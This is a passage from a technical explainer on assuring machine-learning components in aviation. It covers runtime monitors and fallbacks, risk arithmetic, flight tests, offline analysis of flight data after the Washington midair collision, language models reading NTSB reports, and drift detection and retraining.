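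The other limit is the size of the table. HCAS keeps its table small by fixing both aircraft's speeds, but a full version of ACAS Xu would need about 1.2 billion points for each part of the table that one network covers. If each network got the same 0.35% of points wrong, it would need about 4 million corrections instead of about 190. The guarantee also depends on the table, since a safety net will reproduce any unsafe advice in it.

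Safety nets therefore suit small networks that replace a complete, trusted table. They can't correct a runway detector, because it has no such table. When engineers have a simpler function instead of a table, they can use a related design, in which they prove that the network is safe for most inputs and the system sends the rest to the simpler function.

### Calculating the benefit and the cost

Suppose a model makes a hazardous error once in 1,000 flight hours, and a monitor misses one error in 1,000. If the misses are independent of what caused the error, the rate of undetected errors is

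10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ per hour

That would be low enough for the guideline for a major failure condition. Now suppose that 5% of the model's errors come from a cause that also defeats the monitor, such as a wrong terrain map that both use. The rate becomes

10⁻³ × (0.05 + 0.95 × 10⁻³) ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

This is about 50 times as high and no longer meets the guideline. A better monitor would hardly help, as the table shows.

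| Errors that defeat both | Monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of the rest | Monitor misses 1 in 1,000,000 of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.1% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 5% | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

Developers should therefore put more effort into removing shared causes than into improving an already good monitor. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) recommends analysing shared sensors, power, processors, communication, timing, memory and failure modes. In nuclear plants, experience has shown that the main common-cause concern in digital control systems is software faults present in every identical copy, according to *GURU* (2026). The established defence is to use different designs.

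It is hard to show that the shared fraction is small. A developer who wants 95% confidence that it is below 0.1% needs about 3,000 independent model errors by the 3/p rule, and the monitor must catch every one. At one error per 1,000 hours, collecting them takes about 3 million flight hours. Engineers can create errors much faster in a simulator, but those errors come only from causes they think to include.

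The calculation also has to include needless switching. If a monitor triggers falsely once in 10 hours, and each unnecessary manoeuvre has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a hazardous event, false alarms add

0.1 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁶ per hour

That equals the risk that remained with the independent monitor in the first calculation. A sudden climb, for example, could bring a drone close to other traffic, and an abandoned landing uses fuel and adds to the crew's workload. Pilots may also learn to distrust a system that often interrupts them.

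If the monitor must confirm a problem for longer before switching, it raises fewer false alarms but switches later. In the terrain example, each extra half-second adds 10 m to the switching height, so the monitor interrupts some flights that would have been safe. ASTM asks designers to specify an acceptable false-alarm rate, so they have to make this trade-off openly.

### What flight tests have shown

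The best-established example, the automatic ground-collision avoidance system fitted to US Air Force F-16 fighters, contains no machine learning. ASTM uses it to illustrate its standard. The pilot takes the place of the unproved model, since even a trained pilot may become disoriented or lose consciousness. When a crash is imminent, the system takes control, flies a recovery manoeuvre, and returns control once the aircraft is heading clear of the terrain. Engineers have adapted the system to light aircraft and drones.

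The F-16 system shows that a monitor can trigger a fallback late in a dive and still leave it enough room to recover the aircraft. But it detects a hazard that software can calculate from the aircraft's motion and a map, so it provides no evidence that a monitor can recognise an image a neural network will misread.

Taxiing is a natural next step because the aircraft can usually stop. An aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s and braking at 2 m/s² stops in about 6 m, so even a simple fallback has a good chance of keeping it on the pavement. Engineers have used the 2017 ASTM standard to build a demonstration in which several different monitors check a neural network that taxis an aircraft. Researchers He and Schumann, from NASA and the contractor KBR/Wyle, have also combined runtime monitoring with a statistical analysis of a network that keeps a drone on the runway centreline.

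The French company Thales has flown a drone whose network proposes a new path every second. Aviation Week's *Thales Bets On Hybrid AI For Future Automation* reports that the drone has two computers. A fast one runs the network, which Thales considers less than 99% reliable. A slower, highly assured one rejects any path that the drone can't fly or that conflicts with an obstacle database. The slower computer also stores checked paths for ending the flight safely if something fails. In tests in Canada, the drone tracked a car and avoided power lines. The safety argument depends on the obstacle database, since the second computer can't detect a conflict with an obstacle that the database doesn't include.

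Learned agents have also flown the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 fighter that the US Air Force modified for research. In 2023, they flew it in mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16, according to El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI*. Copp (2024) reported in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* that the jet carried the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, at more than 550 miles per hour under AI control the following year.

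Until 2026, the agents had worked with simulated target data. In April 2026, an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 jet, completing 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). In parallel that month, the Air Force Test Pilot School tested improved rules for keeping autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. The Air Force has since begun piloted flights and autonomy tests of other F-16s modified for AI agents, as Stassis reported in July in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (2026).

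These flights show that a learned agent can control a fast aircraft using real sensors, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it fails. Even if all 27 intercepts succeeded at the first attempt, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10% (at 95% confidence). People were also on board. Defense Daily's *X-62A VISTA Used AI For Practice Air-To-Air Intercepts* names two on one of the April flights. Nagarajan and colleagues note that test programmes for autonomous vehicles commonly rely on a safety pilot as a general-purpose fallback. A safety pilot who expects trouble and has trained for the test is a better safeguard than an airline crew during an ordinary landing, so a civil developer can't assume the same protection.

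### When there is no simple fallback

The main objection to runtime assurance is that it works best when there is a simple fallback, and the tasks that most need a neural network are the least likely to have one. An aircraft approaching terrain can climb, but developers use neural networks to find runways in camera images because no conventional program can do this reliably. If a monitor rejects the network's output, the aircraft may have nothing to replace it.

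The fallback may only need to keep the aircraft safe, even if the aircraft can't finish its task. During an approach, for example, the crew or autopilot can abandon the landing and climb away without another system having to find the runway in the image. For this to work, the vision system must indicate when it has no reliable answer. Zheng and colleagues recommend that learned components explicitly report an unknown or degraded result, so the rest of the system doesn't rely on a guess.

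After touchdown, the aircraft can't stop at once, and climbing away is harder than it was before landing. Braking from 70 m/s at 2 m/s² takes 35 seconds and about 1,225 m, and something has to steer throughout. A fallback might use gyroscopes to hold the runway's heading. If that heading were wrong by 0.2°, the aircraft would drift about 4 m sideways before stopping, which a wide runway has room for. An error of 2° would carry it 43 m sideways and off the runway. The fallback therefore needs an accurate runway heading from a source other than the rejected camera, and it also has to cope with crosswinds.

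Another reply is to add a simpler form of perception. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex idea to perception instead of control and lets the learned and safety functions share information. For example, a laser scanner could detect that something solid is ahead without identifying it. This would suit a taxiing aircraft that can stop in 6 m. It would help much less on landing, when the aircraft needs more than a kilometre to stop and the scanner may not detect small objects that far away.

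Some functions still have no adequate fallback. A camera-based traffic detector may be the only equipment on board that can find a glider without a transponder. If the network misses the glider, a monitor that checks its detections has nothing to reject. The pilot might see the glider, but needs enough time to look for it and avoid it. The developer has to rely on evidence about the detector itself, add a different sensor, or limit the detector's use to conditions where a missed aircraft is less dangerous.

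Runtime assurance is still useful despite this objection, but it works best when other sensors can measure the danger and the aircraft has a safe manoeuvre available, as in terrain avoidance. For perception, developers should count a monitor as protection only against the errors it has been shown to catch, and only in phases of flight where the fallback works.

### Monitors for offline models

A fallback is much easier to provide in offline analysis, because the system can send a doubtful case to a person and wait. Suppose a model searches 1,000 photographs of aircraft skin for damage, and a monitor rejects 400 of them as unfamiliar. An inspector who spends 30 seconds on each rejected photograph can check them all in 3 hours and 20 minutes. The same rejection rate would make a landing aid unusable. The extra time doesn't help, though, if the monitor accepts a photograph in which the model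 overlooked a crack.

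## Assuring offline analysis and monitoring in service

People who analyse recorded data usually have time to check a model's results, but they can only check the results they see. Assurance for an offline model therefore concentrates on the cases the model leaves out, and on how far an organisation relies on the results it does report. Once a control model enters service, engineers can monitor it by analysing its recorded flights on the ground, using many of the same methods.

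### A procedure for offline models

Suppose an airline wants a model to search recorded flights for landings that nearly ran off the end of the runway. It could assure the model in six steps.

1. State the decision that the output informs, and who makes it. "Analysts choose 200 flights a month to replay" is specific enough to test. "Improve landing safety" is not.
2. Fix what counts as a miss before seeing any results. The airline might choose "a landing that used more than 95% of the runway and did not reach the top 200". A flight that the model flags but ranks 900th is then a miss, because nobody will replay it.
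3. Test on later periods and other fleets. If the training data end in December 2024, test the model on 2025 flights, then on an aircraft type that contributed no training data. If the detection rate falls from 90% to 60% on the second type, the airline should use the model only on the first.
4. Sample the flights the model did not flag, some at random and some from just below the cut-off.
5. Record the data, the model version, the settings and what the analysts decided, so that a colleague can repeat the work.
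6. Limit what anyone may do on the model's output alone. It might be enough to add a flight to the review list. Dropping an existing check or changing a landing procedure should require evidence from another source.

How often an airline should sample unflagged flights depends on how much it relies on the model. An airline that uses the model only to add flights to its review list could reasonably sample once a year. If it stops reviewing other flights because the model passed them, it needs to sample far more often.

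### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 recorded flights contain an accident precursor, and a detector flags 90% of those 100 flights and 1% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real precursor | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Ordinary flight | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alerts are real, or about 0.9%. The detector classifies about 99% of all flights correctly, but that figure is not useful because a detector that never flagged anything would be correct for about 99.99% of them. For half the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one ordinary flight in 11,000.

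At 15 minutes each, the alerts would take about 2,500 hours to review, roughly a year and a half of one analyst's work. Ranking the alerts by score makes better use of that time. If 60 of the real precursors are among the top 1,000, an analyst can find them in 250 hours, and 6% of the flights reviewed contain a real precursor. But if nobody reviews the remaining alerts, the number of missed precursors rises from 10 to 40.

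A second test can remove most of the false alerts. If it also finds 90% of real precursors and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary flights, it leaves 81 real alerts and about 100 false ones, so 45% of alerts are real. This works only if the two tests' errors are independent. If half of the false alerts come from a faulty speed sensor that both tests use, about 5,050 false alerts remain, and only 1.6% of all alerts are real.

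Random review of unflagged flights can't confirm a 90% detection rate for such rare precursors. An analyst who replays 3,000 of these flights has only about a 3% chance of finding any of the 10 missed precursors. If the analyst finds none, they can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than one unflagged flight in 1,000 contains a precursor, but that still allows almost 1,000 misses. Random review can reveal a large gap in detection, such as a detector that misses precursors across a whole aircraft type.

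Crew reports give a better estimate. If crews reported 40 real precursors without knowing the model's results, and the model flagged 36 of those flights, its detection rate is about 90%, with a plausible range of 76% to 97%. The estimate will be too high if crews and the model both tend to notice the obvious cases.

Air traffic controllers face the same problem with only seconds to respond. Their radar displays warn when two aircraft may come too close. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, cites an estimate that 81% to 87% of these alerts are nuisance alerts, and warns that so many can slow controllers' reactions to a critical one. In the 30 minutes before a fatal collision near Washington, the alert was audible during 18 of the controllers' transmissions.

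### Warnings in the data before the Washington collision

That collision, between an army helicopter and a regional jet, happened on 29 January 2025 half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. It killed all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told Congress how much evidence of the danger already existed.

| Source | What it contained near the airport |
|---|---|
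| Voluntary reports from pilots | 85 with information on close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes, February 2020 to October 2024 |
| TCAS resolution advisories picked up by ground receivers | About 15 a month, April 2023 to March 2025 |
| Automated FAA tracking of aircraft positions | About 390 encounters a month within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet, October 2021 to December 2024 |
| Radar-based data for two helicopter routes | About 5.6 encounters a month within 500 feet, 2018 to 2025 |

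Counting encounters by location would have revealed this pattern without machine learning. The FAA already had a system designed to flag risky events automatically. It produced 874 preliminary reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025, and the agency's reviewers classified none as a near midair collision. According to Homendy, the reviews were subjective and focused on whether anyone had broken a rule. Reviewers also did not normally search the voluntary reports, in which pilots and controllers described close calls.

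The pattern is easier to see with hindsight. The automated tracking covered 15,214 encounters, according to FlightGlobal, and most ended without incident. Gizmodo reports that the FAA reviewed them one at a time. A reviewer working that way could reasonably conclude that each encounter was acceptable, because the risk was visible in how often they happened in the same place.

The reviewers also had no fixed definition of "too close", which step 2 of the procedure is meant to provide. NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* recommends that the FAA create an objective definition of a close encounter and a public database of such events.

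Even with better detection, the FAA might not have acted. After a near collision in 2013, a group of controllers at the tower proposed moving or removing the stretch of helicopter route beside the airport, and they made further proposals in later years. The FAA did not adopt them. It also refused to mark danger areas on the helicopter chart because, it said, "hotspots" referred to ground movement. The NTSB's probable cause includes the FAA's failure to review the data and to act on such recommendations. An organisation that buys a better search tool therefore also needs a named person who must respond to each finding by a set date.

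### The FAA's search for similar risks

The FAA argues that the amount of data is part of the problem. At a Senate hearing in March 2025, its acting head, Chris Rocheleau, said the agency received "tens of millions of pieces" of safety data, FlightGlobal reported. The agency had begun using machine learning and language models to look through incident reports and other records to find airports with similar risks.

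The first case was Las Vegas, where controllers were not warning returning tour helicopters and airliners about each other, according to FAA's *Rotorcraft Safety Roundtable Media Readout* (2025). After they took closer control of the helicopters and gave pilots more warnings, close encounters fell by 30% in three weeks.

The next focus was Burbank and nearby Van Nuys, in the Los Angeles area. The FAA lowered the flight pattern around Van Nuys by 200 feet, saw fewer TCAS alerts for aircraft landing at Burbank, and made the change permanent in January 2026. Homendy recalls in the Los Angeles Times' *Hollywood Burbank Airport at risk of a midair collision* (2026) that airlines had already called her to say that the next midair collision would be there and that the FAA was not listening.

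These results are encouraging, but they are stronger evidence for the changes in procedure than for the search. The FAA gave a percentage for Las Vegas without the counts behind it, so readers can't tell how likely the fall was to be chance. A fall from 20 encounters to 14 could easily be luck, while the same percentage fall from 200 to 140 would be hard to explain that way. To judge the search, the FAA would have to show that the search finds dangers nobody had reported and seldom misses known ones. The FAA's published analysis of helicopter routes left out the Washington airport. The agency later told the NTSB that it had studied that airspace separately, but had not shared the study by the time of the final report.

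A newer tool may provide better evidence. In June, Pawlyk (2026) reported in Politico that the FAA was using Palantir software to predict problems with take-offs and landings. FOD News, summarising the Politico report, says the FAA banned parallel landings at San Francisco in April after the software flagged a cluster of TCAS alerts linked to misapplied landing procedures. According to Jalopnik's *FAA Announces AI Models To Fix Its Safety And Congestion Issues*, the tool looks for recurring patterns rather than single events, and people review its conclusions.

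Much of the work is making records consistent. FAA official Jodi Baker says in Univision's *La Administración Federal de Aviación usará IA para tu vuelo* that one database lists an aircraft as a "Boeing 737" and another lists it as a "B737". If 12 events are recorded under one name and 9 under the other, neither count reaches an alert threshold of 15, although the combined total is 21.

Record-keeping rules can also make an analysis harder to reproduce. An internal AI policy from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026), the FAA's parent department, requires a qualified employee to review AI results used in a final action document. It also has the department delete generative AI prompts and outputs after seven days unless staff have moved them into an official record system. An analyst whose finding might change a flight route should therefore save the prompt, the output and the model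 version the same day.

### Language models that read safety reports

Pilots and investigators describe much of what happened in ordinary prose, which older software handles poorly. Two recent evaluations tested small language models on accident narratives from the NTSB.

*Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 300 narratives for which experts had agreed on a reference list of 3,763 concepts, such as hazards and human factors, and 467 cause-and-effect links. It scored the models by F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of reference items the model finds.

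| Model | Narratives | Best F1 for concepts | Best F1 for links |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters) | 300 | 32% | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B (8 billion parameters) | 35 | 51% | 35% |

Both models are very small by 2026 standards, so the scores don't show what the strongest systems can do. The researchers also chose the 35 narratives by processing order, not at random. Their method of measuring errors is useful for a model of any size.

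Asking a model to quote its evidence, for example, is a weaker check than it appears. With the prompting method that did best on this measure, 59% of SmolLM2's quotations appeared word for word in the narrative. Even an exact quotation may not support the model's conclusion. A model could correctly quote a report that the crew "noted ice on the wing before departure", but those words don't show that ice caused the accident.

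Checking only the items a model produces also fails to detect what it omits. Nanyonga and colleagues describe an earlier project in which three language models scored at least 95% for causes and 98% for links because the team checked only the generated items against the source text. If a narrative contains 12 concepts and a model lists four, all correctly, it scores 100% by that method, but its F1 is 50% because it missed the other eight.

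A model's score can depend as much on how a correct answer is defined as on the model itself. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2025), in *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis*, used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter model to assign human-factors codes, such as decision errors or poor training, to accidents. On a test set of about 100 real narratives, the share given exactly the right set of codes rose from 4% to 18%. On a measure that gives credit for partly correct sets, the model scored 88%.

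Partial matches may be good enough to help an analyst find reports worth reading, but not to count how often fatigue and poor training occur together, since one wrong code changes the count. Ahmadi and colleagues also used GPT-5 to write extra narratives for rare codes but kept these out of the test set. Including them would have meant partly measuring how well one model classifies text generated by another.

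### AI that helps prepare certification evidence

Developers also use AI to prepare the evidence that regulators examine. Xcert AI helps engineers work through certification requirements. AVweb lists it among ten finalists that EASA chose from 50 entries for a competition in September 2026. A language model could also draft requirements, write tests or suggest links between the two.

Some of this work is easy to check automatically, but a check is unreliable if its rule is wrong. Tan distinguishes whether a checker applies its rule correctly from whether the rule captures what the engineers need. For example, the landing-gear warning must sound below 500 feet. If an AI assistant writes the rule using height above sea level instead of height above the ground, even a perfect checker will approve software that never sounds the warning at high-altitude airports.

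A second AI model used to review the first may share its mistakes, as copies of a flight network do. Tan cites a comparison of more than 350 language models that found substantially correlated errors, even between accurate models from different companies. Engineers should therefore measure how many of the first model's mistakes the second catches before relying on it.

Omissions are again the hardest errors to notice. If an assistant lists 40 applicable requirements, an engineer can confirm that all 40 apply without discovering one it left out. It is safer to start from the regulation's full list and have the assistant mark each item as applicable or not, with a reason, so that a missing answer appears as a blank. If nobody will check the result independently, the developer has to consider tool qualification.

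### Helicopter health monitoring

Helicopters have long carried equipment that records vibration from gearboxes, bearings and shafts. After a flight, software on the ground turns the recordings into condition indicators, and engineers look for values that are high or rising. Machine learning can add a model of what is normal for each gearbox, which may reveal small changes that a fixed limit would miss.

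The conditions for relying on monitoring results depend on whether the monitoring adds to existing maintenance or replaces part of it. In its guidance on transport helicopters, the FAA uses the term "credit" for monitoring that changes accepted maintenance, for example by replacing an inspection. The applicant has to consider the whole chain, from the sensor to the mechanic's action, and how severe the consequences of a wrong result could be. The FAA also calls for direct evidence that the method detects the fault in question, such as cases from service or tests on deliberately damaged parts. The method is then introduced into service in a controlled way.

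Suppose a crack takes 50 flight hours to grow from detectable to dangerous, and engineers examine the data every 10 hours. If each of the five examinations has a 60% chance of catching it, and the chances are independent, all five will miss it about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). But if this kind of crack hardly changes the vibration, all five will miss it almost every time. Engineers therefore need direct evidence for each type of fault, which is expensive to get. Even detecting all of 20 deliberately damaged gears would show only that the miss rate is below about 14%, at 95% confidence.

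In 2016, an Airbus EC225 helicopter crashed in Norway after a gear inside its main gearbox cracked from fatigue and broke. The main rotor came off, and all 13 people aboard died. The helicopter's vibration monitoring could not detect the fault and gave no warning. Engineers who rely on such a system should therefore specify which faults it can detect, instead of treating the absence of an alert as proof of a healthy gearbox.

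Small errors also matter if engineers use the helicopter weight estimator from Valot and colleagues to decide when to retire parts, because fatigue damage can rise steeply with load. The estimator's average error was 1.9%. If damage grows with the fifth power of weight, estimates that are always 1.9% too low understate the damage by about 9%. The error is harmless if high and low estimates cancel out. But if one operator's flights always produce low estimates, its parts will stay in service too long, so engineers should check the errors separately for each operator. The design marks an estimate as invalid when the flight data fall outside the model's limits, and maintenance staff could go back to the conservative weight calculation for those flights.

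### Recording a control model's behaviour in service

A control model has to act at once, but engineers can study its decisions later with more information than it had. After a landing, for example, they can reconstruct the aircraft's path from satellite and inertial data and calculate the error in each position the camera system estimated. This can reveal mistakes that the runtime monitor accepted.

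Regulators want such monitoring but have not settled how to do it. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask how an organisation will detect drift, declining performance, misuse and unexpected behaviour after deployment. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) concludes that practical guidance for this phase remains vague or depends on processes led by developers and operators.

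A useful record would contain:

- the versions of the model, the software and the sensors;
- the inputs, or enough of them to repeat the calculation;
- the outputs and any stated uncertainty;
- every rejection by the monitor and every use of the fallback;
- what the crew did, and the later reconstruction of what was true.

Keeping all the data may be impractical. A landing approach with 820 images of 1 MB each produces 0.8 GB, so a fleet that makes 4,000 landings a day would produce more than 3 TB daily. The operator could keep the numerical data from every approach, but keep images only from approaches where the monitor or the crew intervened and from a random 1% of the rest. The random sample would add about 33 GB a day and give engineers a chance to find problems that neither the monitor nor the crew detected.

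### Detecting drift and restricting use

Engineers can compare recent flights with the original test data to check whether the inputs have changed, whether the model or its monitor behaves differently, and whether the errors have grown. The errors are the best evidence but take the longest to obtain. A change in the inputs is only a warning, since a darker winter may make the images look different without making the position estimates worse.

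Suppose the monitor normally rejects 2% of approaches, an average of 20 in each batch of 1,000. At that rate, fewer than one batch in 300 will have 34 or more rejections, so 34 is a reasonable alarm level. If the true rejection rate doubles to 4%, a single batch will trigger the alarm about 85% of the time.

A fleet average can hide a serious local problem. If one airport handles 1% of the landings and repaints its runway, the rejection rate there might jump from 2% to 50%. The fleet's rate would rise only to about 2.5%, which usually would not trigger the alarm. Engineers should therefore check each airport, sensor type and software version separately, but more comparisons produce more false alarms. If they check 1,000 approaches at each of 200 airports using the same alarm level, they should expect a false alarm in about every second round of checks.

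An unexpected fall in the monitor's rejection rate should also trigger an investigation. A slowly failing sensor might produce smooth but wrong data that the monitor accepts more often than good data.

The operator and developer should agree in advance when to restrict the model, because after an alarm there will be pressure to keep flying. They might use these rules:

- If the inputs have changed but the errors have not, keep using the model and examine more flights.
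- If errors have grown at one airport or with one sensor version, remove it from the ODD until engineers have fixed the problem.
- If the monitor accepted a hazardous error, or nobody can explain a rise in errors, stop using the model across the fleet and return to the conventional method.

These rules need deadlines. Homendy notes that the airline in the Washington collision often reviewed TCAS alerts involving its aircraft several months after they happened. A model with a newly discovered fault could make thousands of landings in that time. Restricting a landing aid is fairly easy, because crews can land as they do today. If an aircraft can't fly without the model, restricting the model would ground it, so the developer should have an approved alternative before the aircraft enters service.

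### Why retraining can invalidate earlier evidence

Retraining, the obvious response to drift, produces a different model. The old version's failure-free hours no longer count, and formal proofs about its weights don't apply to the new ones. A safety net has to store a new set of corrections, because the new network gets different inputs wrong. Engineers also have to recalibrate any monitor that uses values from inside the network.

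A retrained model needs to be tested again even if its average score improves, because it can fail on inputs the old model handled correctly. Suppose the old model is wrong on 100 of 10,000 test images and the new one on 80. If the old model got 50 of those 80 right, retraining fixed 70 errors and introduced 50. The taxiing network described earlier got worse overall when researchers added training images of the runway crossing that had caused its errors.

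The test set also becomes less useful each time developers use it to choose between retrained versions, because the generalisation bound becomes looser. If engineers study the failed images and retrain the model to handle them, the bound no longer applies, and they need new test images.

If the function, the ODD and the network's structure stay the same, most of the hazard analysis, the flight code and the timing analysis should still apply. A monitor that uses separate sensors may not need to change either.

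US and European rules divide changes to an approved aircraft design into minor and major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on characteristics that affect airworthiness, such as reliability or how the aircraft operates. The rules do not specify how to classify each kind of change to a trained model, so the table shows a cautious interpretation.

| Change | Evidence to renew | Likely treatment |
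|---|---|---|
| Narrower ODD | Procedures that keep the aircraft inside it | Quick approval, or immediate restriction for safety |
| New weights, same function and ODD | Accuracy, robustness, proofs and comparison with the installed model | Fresh approval, unless the regulator has agreed a change plan |
| New processor or compiler | Timing and comparison of outputs | Fresh approval of the affected evidence |
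| New camera | Data requirements, labels, tests and simulator comparison | Fresh approval |
| Wider ODD, or less human checking | Nearly everything, starting with the hazard analysis | Fresh approval |

### The case for agreeing changes in advance

Under a pre-agreed change plan, the regulator approves the first version together with a procedure for certain future updates. The developer can then release an update without a new approval if it stays within the plan and passes the plan's tests. The US Food and Drug Administration already accepts such plans for medical devices that use AI. It asks developers to describe the planned changes, explain how they will develop and test them, and assess their effects. Aviation has no settled equivalent for trained models.

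The main argument for such plans is that delay also creates risk. If engineers find a fault that causes one hazardous event per 10 million flight hours, and the fleet flies 3 million hours a year, waiting a year for approval of the fix adds an expected 0.3 events. The operator can avoid that by suspending the model, but then loses whatever protection it provides. Slow approval also gives developers a reason to leave small faults unfixed.

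The objection is that nobody can foresee every effect of retraining, so a plan might let a harmful update through without a regulator reviewing it. Small losses can also accumulate. If the plan allows each update to detect aircraft at a rate 0.5 percentage points below the previous version's, ten updates could lower the rate by 5 points without breaking the rule.

A narrow plan can address much of this. It could allow new weights but no change to the network's structure, function or ODD. Every version would have to perform as well as the originally approved one, both overall and in each important condition, on images the developers had never used. The new version could first run silently on a few aircraft while the old one stayed in control, and the operator would keep the old version ready to reinstall. For a level C landing aid with an independent monitor, faster corrections seem to justify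 this plan. It is much harder to justify where no fallback exists, because the first sign of a bad update could be an accident.

An airline can use the same idea for its offline tools. Before replacing the model that selects 200 flights a month, it could run both versions on last month's data. If they agree on 180 flights, analysts need to read only the 20 flights that each version chose alone. If the old version's 20 include a real precursor that the new one ranked too low to select, the airline should find out why before it switches.
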